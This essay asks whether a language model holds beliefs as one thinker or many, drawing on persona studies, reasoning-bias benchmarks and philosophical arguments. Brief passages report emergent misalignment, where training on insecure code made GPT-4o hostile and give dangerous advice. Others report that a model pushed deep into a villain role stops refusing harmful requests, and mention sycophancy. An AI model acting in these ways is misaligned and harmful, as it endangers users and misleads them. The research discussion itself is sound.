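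Andreas demonstrated this with an encyclopedia that has three types of author. A-types believe one set of statements, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whom nothing in the text identifies. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, to predict them.

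The network's own articles were about as varied as the originals. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type, and the other 36% fitted only an O-type. Andreas then used a simple classifier to predict the author's type from the network's internal state after the fifth token of an article, and it was right 98% of the time. If the two sets share no statements and each token is one statement, little improvement is possible, because one O-type article in 16 starts with five statements from the same set and looks like the work of an A-type or B-type. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time, which is evidence that the representation of the author affects the text.

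He found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of the network's units came to track whether a review was favourable. It predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer had given a high or low score, although the network was trained without the scores. Setting the unit's value high made the network write praise, and setting it low made it write complaints.

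Andreas concluded that the encyclopedia network as a whole believes nothing about its toy world, since its articles contradict each other. He said the same of any language model whose training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs. On his account, only the individual agents that the model represents in a given context have beliefs. If he is right, researchers who test a model for consistency across unrelated prompts have no reason to expect to find it. But his argument is weaker where the people who wrote the training text agree. If everyone who mentions the capital of France says it is Paris, the model will give that answer whichever writer it infers, and there is little harm in attributing the belief to the model as a whole.

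The models of 2022 often failed to write as one consistent author even within a single text. In one of Andreas's examples, from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says that she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and also that her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied a similar idea to chatbots. Before a conversation begins, the developer supplies a hidden preamble that describes a dialogue with, say, a helpful assistant. The model plays that role by continuing the dialogue as someone who fits the description would. The conversation can add to the preamble or override it, which is how users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into declaring its love for them in 2023.

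Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like an improviser, whose character is decided during the scene, than an actor in a scripted play, who learns about her character beforehand. They describe the model as keeping a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. The second row of the table is a small example, because authors 1 and 3 both still fit.

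They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot is the player who thinks of the object. The user eventually gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. So the chatbot hadn't chosen a particular object at the start, whereas a person playing fairly would have.

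Shanahan and colleagues point out that this is easy to fix by letting the model write down an object in notes the user can't see. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so they can commit to an object if the notes stay in their input. The game is therefore weaker evidence of a fixed difference between models and people than it was in 2023. People, too, lack settled opinions on many subjects until somebody asks.

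Shanahan and colleagues are stricter about belief than Andreas. Andreas allows that a model can have beliefs in the limited sense in which a robot's mapping system has them. Shanahan and colleagues say that the characters can appear to have beliefs, but that the system producing them has none, and that a base model has no true voice behind its roles. Suppose a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the world champions. A person who said so might be mistaken in good faith, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

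### What researchers have since found inside models

Beckmann and Butlin survey later evidence that some characters depend on identifiable structures inside a model. This evidence counts against the objection that a "character" in these accounts is only a way of describing some text.

Much of this research began by accident, when Jan Betley was training a model to write insecure computer code for an unrelated experiment, asked it about its values, and got the reply that it was misaligned. He and his colleagues then showed that GPT-4o, trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, often produced hostile statements about humans and dangerous advice on topics unrelated to programming, while models trained on secure code did not. The code can't have taught the model what a villain would say about politics or medicine, so it must already have been able to produce those answers, and the training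 made it more likely to do so.

Several research teams then looked for the cause. At each step of its processing, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *persona vector* is the direction from the model's positions when it suppresses a trait, such as malice, to its positions when it displays that trait. Pushing the model along the malice vector made its answers malicious, and pushing it in the opposite direction stopped this. The pushes worked only in a narrow band of middle layers. Beckmann and Butlin infer that these directions work like early switches that select among ways of answering the model has already learned.

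Lu and colleagues mapped a wider range of characters by having three models answer questions in 275 roles, including analyst, bohemian and ghost, and averaging the models' internal activity for each role. In all three models, the main difference was between roles that resemble a chatbot's usual helpful manner, such as librarian or teacher, and fantastical or deviant ones, such as demon or nomad. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma 2 27B, while Llama 3.3 70B required 19. Even a few dimensions can distinguish many characters, just as latitude and longitude can distinguish every house in a city.

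Beckmann and Butlin therefore ask whether models tend to settle in particular regions of this space. They find partial evidence for three such regions: the helpful assistant, the villain, and a character that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gradually steered Qwen 3 32B towards talking about its own experience over a long conversation. The model moved away from the assistant region and began to say it was conscious. When the researchers limited how far it could move, the claims disappeared.

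Beckmann and Butlin used the same kind of conversation to find out how a character persists. They left its text unchanged but edited the internal results that the model had stored for the chatbot's turns, shifting them about 15% towards the assistant. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a language model. An automated judge also rated, from 0 to 9, how much the answers to 12 further questions resembled Aura's. The average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 after the edit.

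So the chatbot's character depended partly on stored internal results and not just on the words in the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model. They also found that the character seems to switch off while the model reads the user's messages. During that time, the same internal direction appears to represent the user instead.

### Which thing would hold the belief?

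We could attribute an opinion about eggs to the model's weights, the run, the conversation as a continuing thread, or the character.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to attribute beliefs to the thread. He calls them "quasi-beliefs" to avoid assuming that a chatbot has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition: a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Chalmers says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment meets this definition. He rejects the weights as the holder of quasi-beliefs because they are an abstract object, they don't change during a conversation, and their behaviour differs too much between conversations. He also rejects the hardware, because one conversation can pass through several machines.

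A thread is a series of processing steps, each passing the conversation history to the next. Chalmers treats this passing of history as a form of memory. He compares threads to the office workers in the television series *Severance*, who undergo a procedure that gives them separate memories for work and for home. Counting by memories rather than bodies makes each worker two subjects instead of one. Chalmers is sympathetic to counting by memories, which would make two conversations with a chatbot two subjects.

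When a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, for instance to send a hard question to a more capable one, the thread continues but the run ends. Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same thing. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to build its own from the transcript. They give the example of Claude completing a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. A different model that took over after "His hunger" would receive the whole transcript, including those two words, but it would lose the plan, which is something close to an intention, and might end the line with "habit".

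Congdon doubts that a thread is one continuing thing, because in principle one could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and he expects that the text would still make sense. He also notes that a user can tell a chatbot to behave as a Python interpreter, after which the thread continues but hardly any of its apparent beliefs and desires remain.

Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of counting minds by character instead. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of a run in which one character is active. If the assistant turns into Aura halfway through, one mind has replaced another. Those who count minds by run can reply with the case of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but few people take this literally. Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger reason to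 count by run is that Aura can still draw on everything the model stored while playing the assistant, so the instance-persona view implies that a new mind would start with another mind's memories.

On the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that operate whenever a given character is active, in any conversation. Suppose a user becomes attached to a character called Aura, loses her account, and brings out the same character in a new conversation. She might reasonably feel that she had found Aura again. But the two conversations share no memories, which is a difficulty for this view.

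These choices give different verdicts on familiar cases.

| What holds the belief | Two conversations with the assistant give opposite answers about eggs | The assistant turns into Aura within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | one believer contradicts itself | one believer changes |
| Run or thread | two believers disagree | one believer changes |
| Character within a run | two believers disagree | one believer replaces another |
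| Character across runs | one believer contradicts itself | one believer replaces another |

Beckmann and Butlin do not choose between the run and their two new views. They defend the model-persona view against the charge that it permits contradictory beliefs. They say that if two users tell Aura different things, its conflicting beliefs are no stranger than a person's conflicting beliefs at different times, because different experiences explain them. This defense doesn't help with the egg case, where both users asked the same question and supplied no information, so only the random draw differed. Anyone who attributes the opinion to the character across conversations has to say that the character either contradicts itself for no reason or has no settled opinion about eggs.

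Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, suggest a way to test such claims. They gave models cases to judge, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, and used 16 different prompts for each case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They checked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked roughly 80 to 95% of pairs of answers in the right order, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. The results for highly capable models count against treating every answer as the work of a separate believer, at least when the prompts don't call for different characters.

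In a further test, Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case, then branched the conversation to question several copies that shared the same reasoning. The model's degree of belief had changed meaningfully as it reasoned. So it can make sense to attribute one opinion to the model before it has thought about a case and a different one to a particular conversation afterwards.

### A team of identical writers

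Running a chatbot on many machines may not be another reason to compare it to many people. The research organisation Rethink Priorities likens a chatbot service to an agency of writers with whom a customer composes a script by post. A different writer may answer each line she sends, and he may add ten words to other people's scripts for every word he adds to hers. But the writers are all clones, and each reads the whole script before adding to it, so she never notices the change.

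Birch draws a sceptical conclusion from a similar comparison. He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. The doctor assures her that she will really be seeing the same one, because each successor receives a full transcript. Birch thinks this is absurd. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that Birch's doctors differ from one another in ways that two copies of a model do not. If the second doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the first, they argue, it would be much less absurd to say that the patient's relationship with her doctor had continued. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post makes the related point that a simulation of a brain could run on several computers and still be one coherent person. The author answers that he had not meant to rule this out, and that the differences from human conversation matter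 mainly for how we interpret what chatbots write.

The reply to Birch seems right about belief. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another machine with the same model, that machine usually rebuilds the stored results from the transcript, and they come out almost identical. The move makes practically no difference to what the chatbot is likely to write next, so it gives us no reason to attribute different beliefs. The egg case is different because it involves two scripts, and the clone who worked on the second never saw the first.

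Keeling and Street concede that their reply covers only copies of the same model. For other cases, they argue that the user and the model jointly simulate the chatbot's character, so its mind is spread over both rather than contained in the model. They compare it to a character in Dungeons & Dragons, such as a ruthless queen whom the players create together by responding to what each of them says. On this account, the character can survive a change of model.

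This fits a long exchange with Aura better than a single question about eggs, where the user contributes hardly anything. It also fits poorly with automated tests. In those, a program sends the questions and nobody is imagining a character while the model answers, yet the answers are no less predictable.

### Authors, characters and actors

Some of a model's characters match no real author, such as the "ghost" and "hive" roles in the study by Lu and colleagues. Even Andreas's network learned only the type of author, which was all it needed. So a model's ability to write as 275 characters does not show that it contains the opinions of 275 people, and a survey of those characters would not measure the opinions of the people who wrote its training text.

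Having many characters also doesn't make something many people. We count an actor who plays both a murderer and a saint as one person, partly because she keeps her own beliefs in every role. If she plays a man who thinks the Earth is flat, she still believes it is round. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has beliefs of its own that continue beneath its characters.

Recent experimental results are more mixed. Sturgeon and colleagues studied how models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. According to Beckmann and Butlin, this hardly changed when a model convincingly played a historical figure such as Charles Darwin, but it changed more widely in models that narrow training had turned into villains. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal marker of truth can depend on the character it has adopted. Behaviour can differ in the same way. A helpful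 assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed much deeper into the role does not.

A model playing a shallow role like Darwin is comparable to one actor, because its sense of what is true stays much the same. The comparison fails for deeper changes, where the model's view of the facts and willingness to do harm change with the character, as an ordinary actor's would not. In those cases, we would have to ask each character separately what it believed.

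## A model that answers the same reasoning puzzle differently each time

A model may answer the same question differently even when the wording is identical and nobody has asked it to play a role, so a change of character can't explain every change of answer. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) counts this as a kind of irrationality, while someone who compares the model to many people can call it disagreement. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know how consistent people are on such questions and whether a thing must be rational to think at all.

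### Twelve puzzles, ten times each

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used puzzles that psychologists designed to expose errors in human reasoning. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank clerk, or a bank clerk who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank clerk is also a bank clerk.

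The researchers gave seven models twelve such tasks, ten times each, for 120 answers per model. They left the temperature at its default, as most users do. They defined a rational agent as one that reasons according to the rules of logic and probability. They also recorded whether each wrong answer showed the bias people typically show on that task.

| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Typical human error | Other error | No answer |
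|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70b | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 13b | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7b | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

For every model, most errors were unlike the typical human one. In one case, Llama 2 7b explained that a game-show contestant would lose if he kept his door and win if he switched, then concluded that it didn't matter whether he switched. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also reported that the same model often solved a task in one run and reasoned illogically about it in the next. They called this inconsistency "another form of irrationality".

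The percentages in the table don't measure that inconsistency. A model that always solved eight of the tasks and never solved the other four would score 67% even if it never changed an answer. GPT-4's 69.2% is 83 correct answers out of 120, with ten attempts at each task. Since 83 isn't a multiple of ten, GPT-4 must have solved at least one task on some attempts and failed it on others, but we can't work out from the total how many tasks this happened on.

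### Newer models

All seven models are now several generations old. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) notes that newer models do better on typical cognitive tasks. It also says that studies of cognitive bias in models have reached apparently contradictory conclusions, partly because they used different models and set-ups.

Models' scores have improved, but their answers still vary. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 and other models frequently gave different answers to identical prompts, even when the task had one clear answer and the sampling had no deliberate randomness. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, scores more recent models separately for accuracy and for consistency over repeated runs. The gap between the two scores indicates how many of a model's correct answers change from run to run.

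| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 15.7 |

The gap averaged 10.3 points across the models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less consistent, so a model can be better at solving puzzles without being more consistent.

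In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce these mistakes in models. He tested models from four families on 30 short scenarios covering six biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. He set increasing limits on how much they could reason, up to 8,192 tokens, and collected 12,350 responses. Where the scores changed, they moved further from the human pattern. People often make these mistakes when they answer quickly and intuitively, but this result makes it harder to explain a model's errors as those of one person in a hurry.

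### People who answer twice

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi repeated each task because the models' answers varied, but they noted that researchers would ask a human participant only once. On Mastodon, the cognitive scientist Ulrike Hahn objected that the study therefore assumes how consistent people are instead of measuring it. She added that people and models might still differ in consistency.

*Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni, 2026) analyses data from 100 people who worked through all 64 classical syllogisms twice, a week apart, with no feedback after the first session. A syllogism has two premises, such as "All architects are bakers" and "All chemists are bakers". Nothing follows from these about architects and chemists. But in an earlier analysis of six studies, 47% of participants concluded that all architects are chemists, and 31%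 correctly answered that nothing follows.

Many people did better the second time, so their answers had changed. To measure how much, Bombach and colleagues describe each conclusion by four yes-or-no features that record whether it is universal, whether it is affirmative, and which group it is about. "All architects are chemists" differs from "Some architects are not chemists" in two features and from "no valid conclusion" in three. Combining these differences over all 64 syllogisms gives a distance between two sets of answers. They found that reasoning patterns were stable within a person, in that someone's first set of answers was closer to her own second set than to another person's.

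Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found something similar with everyday questions, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder when somebody turns on the stove. Their first group of 142 people chose the correct answer from two options 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Later in the session, they gave a second group of 70 people another try at some of the questions those people had got wrong. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second occasions was 0.60. People tended to repeat their errors and even defended them.

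A correlation of 0.60 is moderate, and it doesn't measure how often individual answers changed. Memory also complicates the comparison, because someone who hears the Linda problem ten times in a row will remember her answer and probably repeat it, while a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the others. A week's gap reduces the effect of memory but does not remove it.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) did retest both people and models, and found the models less stable. But it used personality questionnaires, on which people's scores from the two tests correlated at 0.72 to 0.93, and a person can describe themselves consistently without reasoning consistently. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did not show that models are less consistent than people on their puzzles, though they may well be right.

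*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, distinguishes treating a model as a population of responses from treating it as a single entity. The syllogism study suggests a test of whether a model's runs resemble different people. Researchers could give a model all 64 syllogisms twice within each of 100 conversations, changing the nouns so that it couldn't copy its earlier answers. If the two sets of answers from the same conversation were more alike than sets from different conversations, each conversation would have its own way of reasoning, as a person does.

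Suppose instead that the model has a 70% chance of solving each syllogism in every conversation. For any two conversations, there will be about 27 of the 64 syllogisms that one gets right and the other gets wrong (64 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 26.9). Two attempts within one conversation will differ by just as much, so a hundred such conversations would be more like one very inconsistent person than like a hundred people.

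Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, had several copies of the same model interact and found that the resulting "AI society" was more homogeneous than human society. This gives some reason to doubt that a model's copies differ in outlook as much as different people do, although the evidence is indirect because the tests involved games and group decisions rather than syllogisms.

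### Stoljar and Zhang's argument

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from a model's failures of rationality than that it thinks badly. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because if the model thought, it would have to be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain the premises in *How LLMs Might Think*. In Stoljar and Zhang's sense, someone is rational if most of her inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs she starts from entail or support the one she ends with.

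The first premise rests on the idea that thinkers are by nature rational. Stoljar and Zhang ask us to imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence, so that none of its supposed beliefs supports any other. They think it is better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is a spectacularly irrational one. The premise is meant to hold only for the most part, so it allows for the biases psychologists have found in people.

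The second premise is that ChatGPT would not respond correctly to its evidence, which they argue consists of statistical patterns in text. If it moved from the fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" to the belief that Paris is the capital of France, it would confuse facts about words with facts about the world. They accept that its conclusions, like its evidence, might be about words. Its inferences could then be correct, but it would learn only about text.

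This argument doesn't depend on a model's answers varying between runs, and a low score on the puzzles would not establish the second premise. Bombach and colleagues divided their participants into three groups by how they answered. Two of the groups solved only 38% and 30% of the syllogisms, yet no one doubts that their members think. Psychologists choose such tasks because people find them hard, so the scores are weak evidence about most of the inferences a person or model makes.

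The account of evidence is the weaker part of the second premise. A historian's evidence about Julius Caesar consists largely of texts, but her conclusions are about Caesar. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that she already knows from experience what soldiers and rivers are. But then they would need to show that text alone can't support beliefs about the world, which is a much stronger claim than that models often reason badly.

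### Thinking badly and thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that anything that is irrational also thinks, because it makes incorrect inferences, and making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a kind of thinking. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework, for example, does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

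They argue that very different theories of inference support this. On one theory, an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind. The rule could be a bad one, such as one that permits "if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained". On Cameron Buckner's theory, animals can infer by judging that a situation resembles earlier ones. A lioness who has learned that giraffes get stuck in a sandy riverbed might attack one there when the sand is slightly too shallow to trap it, and get kicked. She has still made an inference, because she judged that the situation resembled earlier ones.

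Gottlieb and colleagues are right that only something able to think can be irrational. But an interpreter can't tell from this whether something that gives strange answers is irrational or isn't making inferences at all. Interpretationists start by assuming that whatever they are interpreting is roughly rational. If nothing it does fits that assumption, they have no basis for attributing one belief to it over another. They therefore have a reason to accept the first premise, which this reply doesn't address.

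Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that models, if they think at all, think only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. They consider such thinking *arational* rather than irrational, meaning that standards of rationality do not apply to it. Someone who hears "doctor" and thinks of a nurse today and a hospital tomorrow has not contradicted herself. If all of a model's thinking were like this, its answers would be neither irrational when they varied nor rational when they were correct.

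Gottlieb and colleagues identify an association by what can change it. After a bout of food poisoning, a person may feel sick at the smell of a dish even when she knows the dish was harmless. An argument won't remove the association, but repeated exposure without sickness may weaken it, as may pairing the smell with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues say that developers change models in these two ways. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop continuing "sleep" with "furiously" if further training shows it many sentences in which other words follow "sleep". Low ratings from human judges can make a model less likely to call users' questions stupid. They exclude changing the temperature because it alters the output without acting directly on any particular transition between thoughts, much as an electrode in the brain might.

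Users can change a chatbot's answers by giving it reasons, but Gottlieb and colleagues deny that this shows the chatbot is moved rationally. They argue that a reason can move someone rationally only if she comes to believe it, and that a model's beliefs would depend on its weights, which do not change during a chat.

This reply depends on what is being compared to a person. In a footnote, Gottlieb and colleagues ask whether they are talking about a model such as GPT-5 or its many instances, and they hope the answer doesn't affect their argument. But if a conversation can have beliefs, those beliefs may depend on its stored internal results as well as the model's weights, as the Aura character did in Beckmann and Butlin's experiment. New messages add to these results, so a conversation may be able to take a reason into account even if the weights cannot. At most, then, Gottlieb and colleagues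 have shown that the underlying model thinks by association, not that an individual conversation does.

### When coherence is required

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues also separate the arational from the irrational. A toaster is arational because no standard of rationality applies to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a standard that applies to her. They ask when such a standard applies to a model, and focus on coherence, which forbids believing something and its opposite at the same time.

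Hofweber and colleagues argue that people ought to be coherent because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A base model only has to predict its training text, so it is doing what it should when it reproduces contradictions in that text. But if developers reward a model for being truthful during post-training, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and contradictory states can't all fulfil that function. On this account, an assistant trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent, but the base models described by Andreas and by Betz and Richardson need not be. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

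The standard applies to beliefs that one believer holds at one time, so we still need to know whether two conversations share a believer. Hofweber and colleagues treat the model as the believer and define its credence, or strength of belief, from its probabilities of assenting and dissenting when asked whether something is the case:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose a model asked about eggs and heart disease has a 56% chance of saying some form of yes, a 24% chance of saying some form of no, and a 20% chance of avoiding the question. Leaving out the avoided answers, its credence is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.7. On this view the model is one believer who is 70% sure, and conflicting answers in two runs do not mean that it has contradictory beliefs. Instead, it expresses its uncertainty badly. A person who was 70% sure would say "probably" each time, rather than a flat yes seven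 times out of ten and a flat no the other three.

This defence of the single believer works less well for reasoning puzzles. Probability theory requires complete confidence in logical truths, so a model is incoherent if it has a credence of only 0.7 that a woman is at least as likely to be a bank clerk as a feminist bank clerk. Ordinary people also fall short of this standard, as the syllogism results show, so the failure doesn't distinguish a model from a person. But the model is still irrational by this strict standard, even if we treat it as one believer with one credence.

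In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) draw on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to decide whether strange behaviour in another culture is irrational or they have misunderstood it. They recommend a pragmatic and pluralist approach, which they say also helps show when a non-rational explanation would be better.

The odd answers that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report don't all have the same explanation. Llama 2 70b refused to answer the Linda problem because it treated the question as containing harmful stereotypes. The refusal looks irrational as an attempt at the puzzle but makes sense for a system trained to avoid offensive content. Llama 2 7b's conclusion about the game show contradicts what it had just written, so it may well be a reasoning error. When a model gives two different answers to the same prompt because of random sampling,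 what it has learned explains the spread of answers, but only the sampling explains which one it gives each time.

### Disagreement instead of irrationality

If we gave ten people the Linda problem and seven solved it, we would say that they disagreed, not that the group was irrational for giving two answers. Someone who compares a model to many people can reply to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi that the same description could fit ten runs that split seven to three.

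The reply answers less of the charge than it seems to. The two doctors who disagree about eggs may have read different studies. But a logic puzzle supplies everything needed to solve it, so if two people give incompatible answers, at least one has made a mistake. If we compare the model to many people, it no longer contradicts itself between runs, but it makes just as many errors, because the three wrong runs are now three people who reasoned badly.

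The reply also doesn't cover contradictions within a single run. In one task, the model had to say which of four letters to turn over to check that any letter to the United States had a 90-cent stamp. Bard correctly explained that it had to turn over letters 3 and 4, but its answer named only letter 4. In 13% of its responses, Bard reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer. To call this disagreement, we would have to attribute one short response to two thinkers.

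A deeper problem is that a crowd of thinkers need not itself be a thinker. The 100 people in the syllogism study all think, but they don't together form a further mind that thinks about architects and bakers. If a model is like that crowd, it can't be irrational, but only because it isn't the sort of thing that has thoughts. Anyone who defends the model this way would be conceding that it has no beliefs, which is close to what Stoljar and Zhang wanted to prove.

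Whether their premises still hold depends on the kind of group. The first premise, that a thinker is rational, doesn't apply to a loose crowd that doesn't think. Such a crowd can still have beliefs in a thin, aggregate sense, but because of the discursive dilemma these need not be consistent, so the crowd need not be rational. The premise is much more plausible for an organised group that forms views and acts on them.

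Even for organised groups, the standard of rationality can differ from the one for their members, so the same players could do well by one and badly by the other. Zhou and colleagues count a player as more rational in a one-off prisoner's dilemma the more often it betrays its partner, because betrayal gives it a better result whatever the partner does. But two players who betray each other end up worse off than two who cooperate. To assess collective rationality, Zhou and colleagues use several games, including a repeated version of this one, and measure how close the players come to the best possible joint result.

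Stoljar and Zhang's second premise, that the subject would not respond correctly to its evidence, does not apply to the people who wrote the training text. They had evidence about the world, since many of them had been to Paris, and they often reasoned well from it. But a model that repeats their conclusions has not thereby made the inferences itself. Treating the model's runs as many subjects does not weaken the premise either. If a model's only evidence is about patterns in text, every run has the same limitation, and adding more runs does not add any contact with Paris.

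Defenders of comparing a model to many people can still say that something has beliefs if they hold that each run thinks but the collection does not. We can then judge each run by the ordinary standard for one person and describe the runs together as we would a population. This seems the best version of the reply. But it means that we should no longer say that a model as a whole is rational or made a mistake, except as a summary of its runs. It also compares each thinker to one person and uses the comparison with many people only to describe the runs statistically.

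### Showing a model both of its answers

Discovering that two answers conflict should have different consequences depending on whether one thinker gave both. If a woman learns that she solved a puzzle correctly last week and got it wrong today, she has reason to withdraw today's answer and to trust herself a little less on similar puzzles. If she learns instead that two strangers gave those answers, she can say that one of them is wrong without doubting herself.

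Researchers could ask a model the same puzzle in many separate conversations and pick out pairs of conflicting answers. In new conversations, they would show it both answers, saying either that it had given both or that each came from a different system. They would then ask which answer was right, and how confident it was that it could solve a similar puzzle it had not yet seen. A model that treated one answer as its own error should lose confidence mainly when told that it had given both answers.

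An apology would not be enough to show that a model recognised its mistake, because developers train assistants to be polite and to accept correction. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* discusses sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to what a user seems to believe, and tests models with plausible wrong answers taken from other models. Those wrong answers could also serve as a control. If a model apologised just as readily for a wrong answer it had never given, its apology would show deference to the user rather than recognition of a mistake.

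The closest existing design is in *Illusions of reflection* (2025), which asked eight models to invent new puzzles of the kind that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, then to reflect on their failures and try again. Because a second attempt may succeed by luck, the models also replaced failed puzzles without using any strategy from their reflections, as a comparison. The study reports systematic failures of reflection, but it tested whether models could correct their work, not whether they distinguished their own errors from someone else's.

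The proposed test should also count how the new conversations resolve the conflict. If 98 out of 100 choose the same answer after seeing both, the model has a fairly settled view that its first answers sometimes failed to express. If they split 70 to 30 again, the disagreement remains, and reporting the split would be more accurate than saying what the model thinks. Agreement alone wouldn't show that there is one thinker, since a hundred people might also agree after seeing a good argument. Researchers would also need to observe the loss of confidence. They should give the same test to people, some of whom will defend their mistakes, as participants did in Studdiford and Lupyan's study.

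## Estimates and forecasts that match those of several people

Two wrong estimates can average out to a good one, whereas two incompatible answers to a logic puzzle have no better answer halfway between them. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) retell the best-known example of this averaging in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. At a livestock show in 1906, the scientist Francis Galton collected 800 guesses of how much an ox would weigh once butchered. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

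If training on many people's writing already does this kind of averaging, a single answer from a language model should be about as accurate as the average of several people's answers.

### The number needed to beat

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Trott (2024) introduced a measure called the "number needed to beat", which is the smallest number of people whose averaged judgments are better than the model's.

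Trott used published ratings of English words, each an average over earlier raters, as the correct answers. GPT-4 rated the same words one at a time, at a temperature of 0, with nearly the same instructions as the original raters. Trott then recruited new people online and had each of them rate one list of about 50 to 84 items. For every list, he calculated the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the published ones. He did the same for each new rater alone, then for the averages of random pairs, random threes and so on. The "number needed to beat" is the smallest group size at which the people's averages correlated significantly better with the published ratings than GPT-4's ratings did.

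| What the raters judged | GPT-4's correlation | Average person's correlation | Number needed to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How related two uses of a word are, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| How concrete a word's meaning is | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| How much a word's form resembles its meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

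How good a rater GPT-4 seems to be depends on whether we compare it to one person or to several. At judging how positive a word is, it did better than about 80% of the individual participants but seemed slightly worse than a panel of 11 average people.

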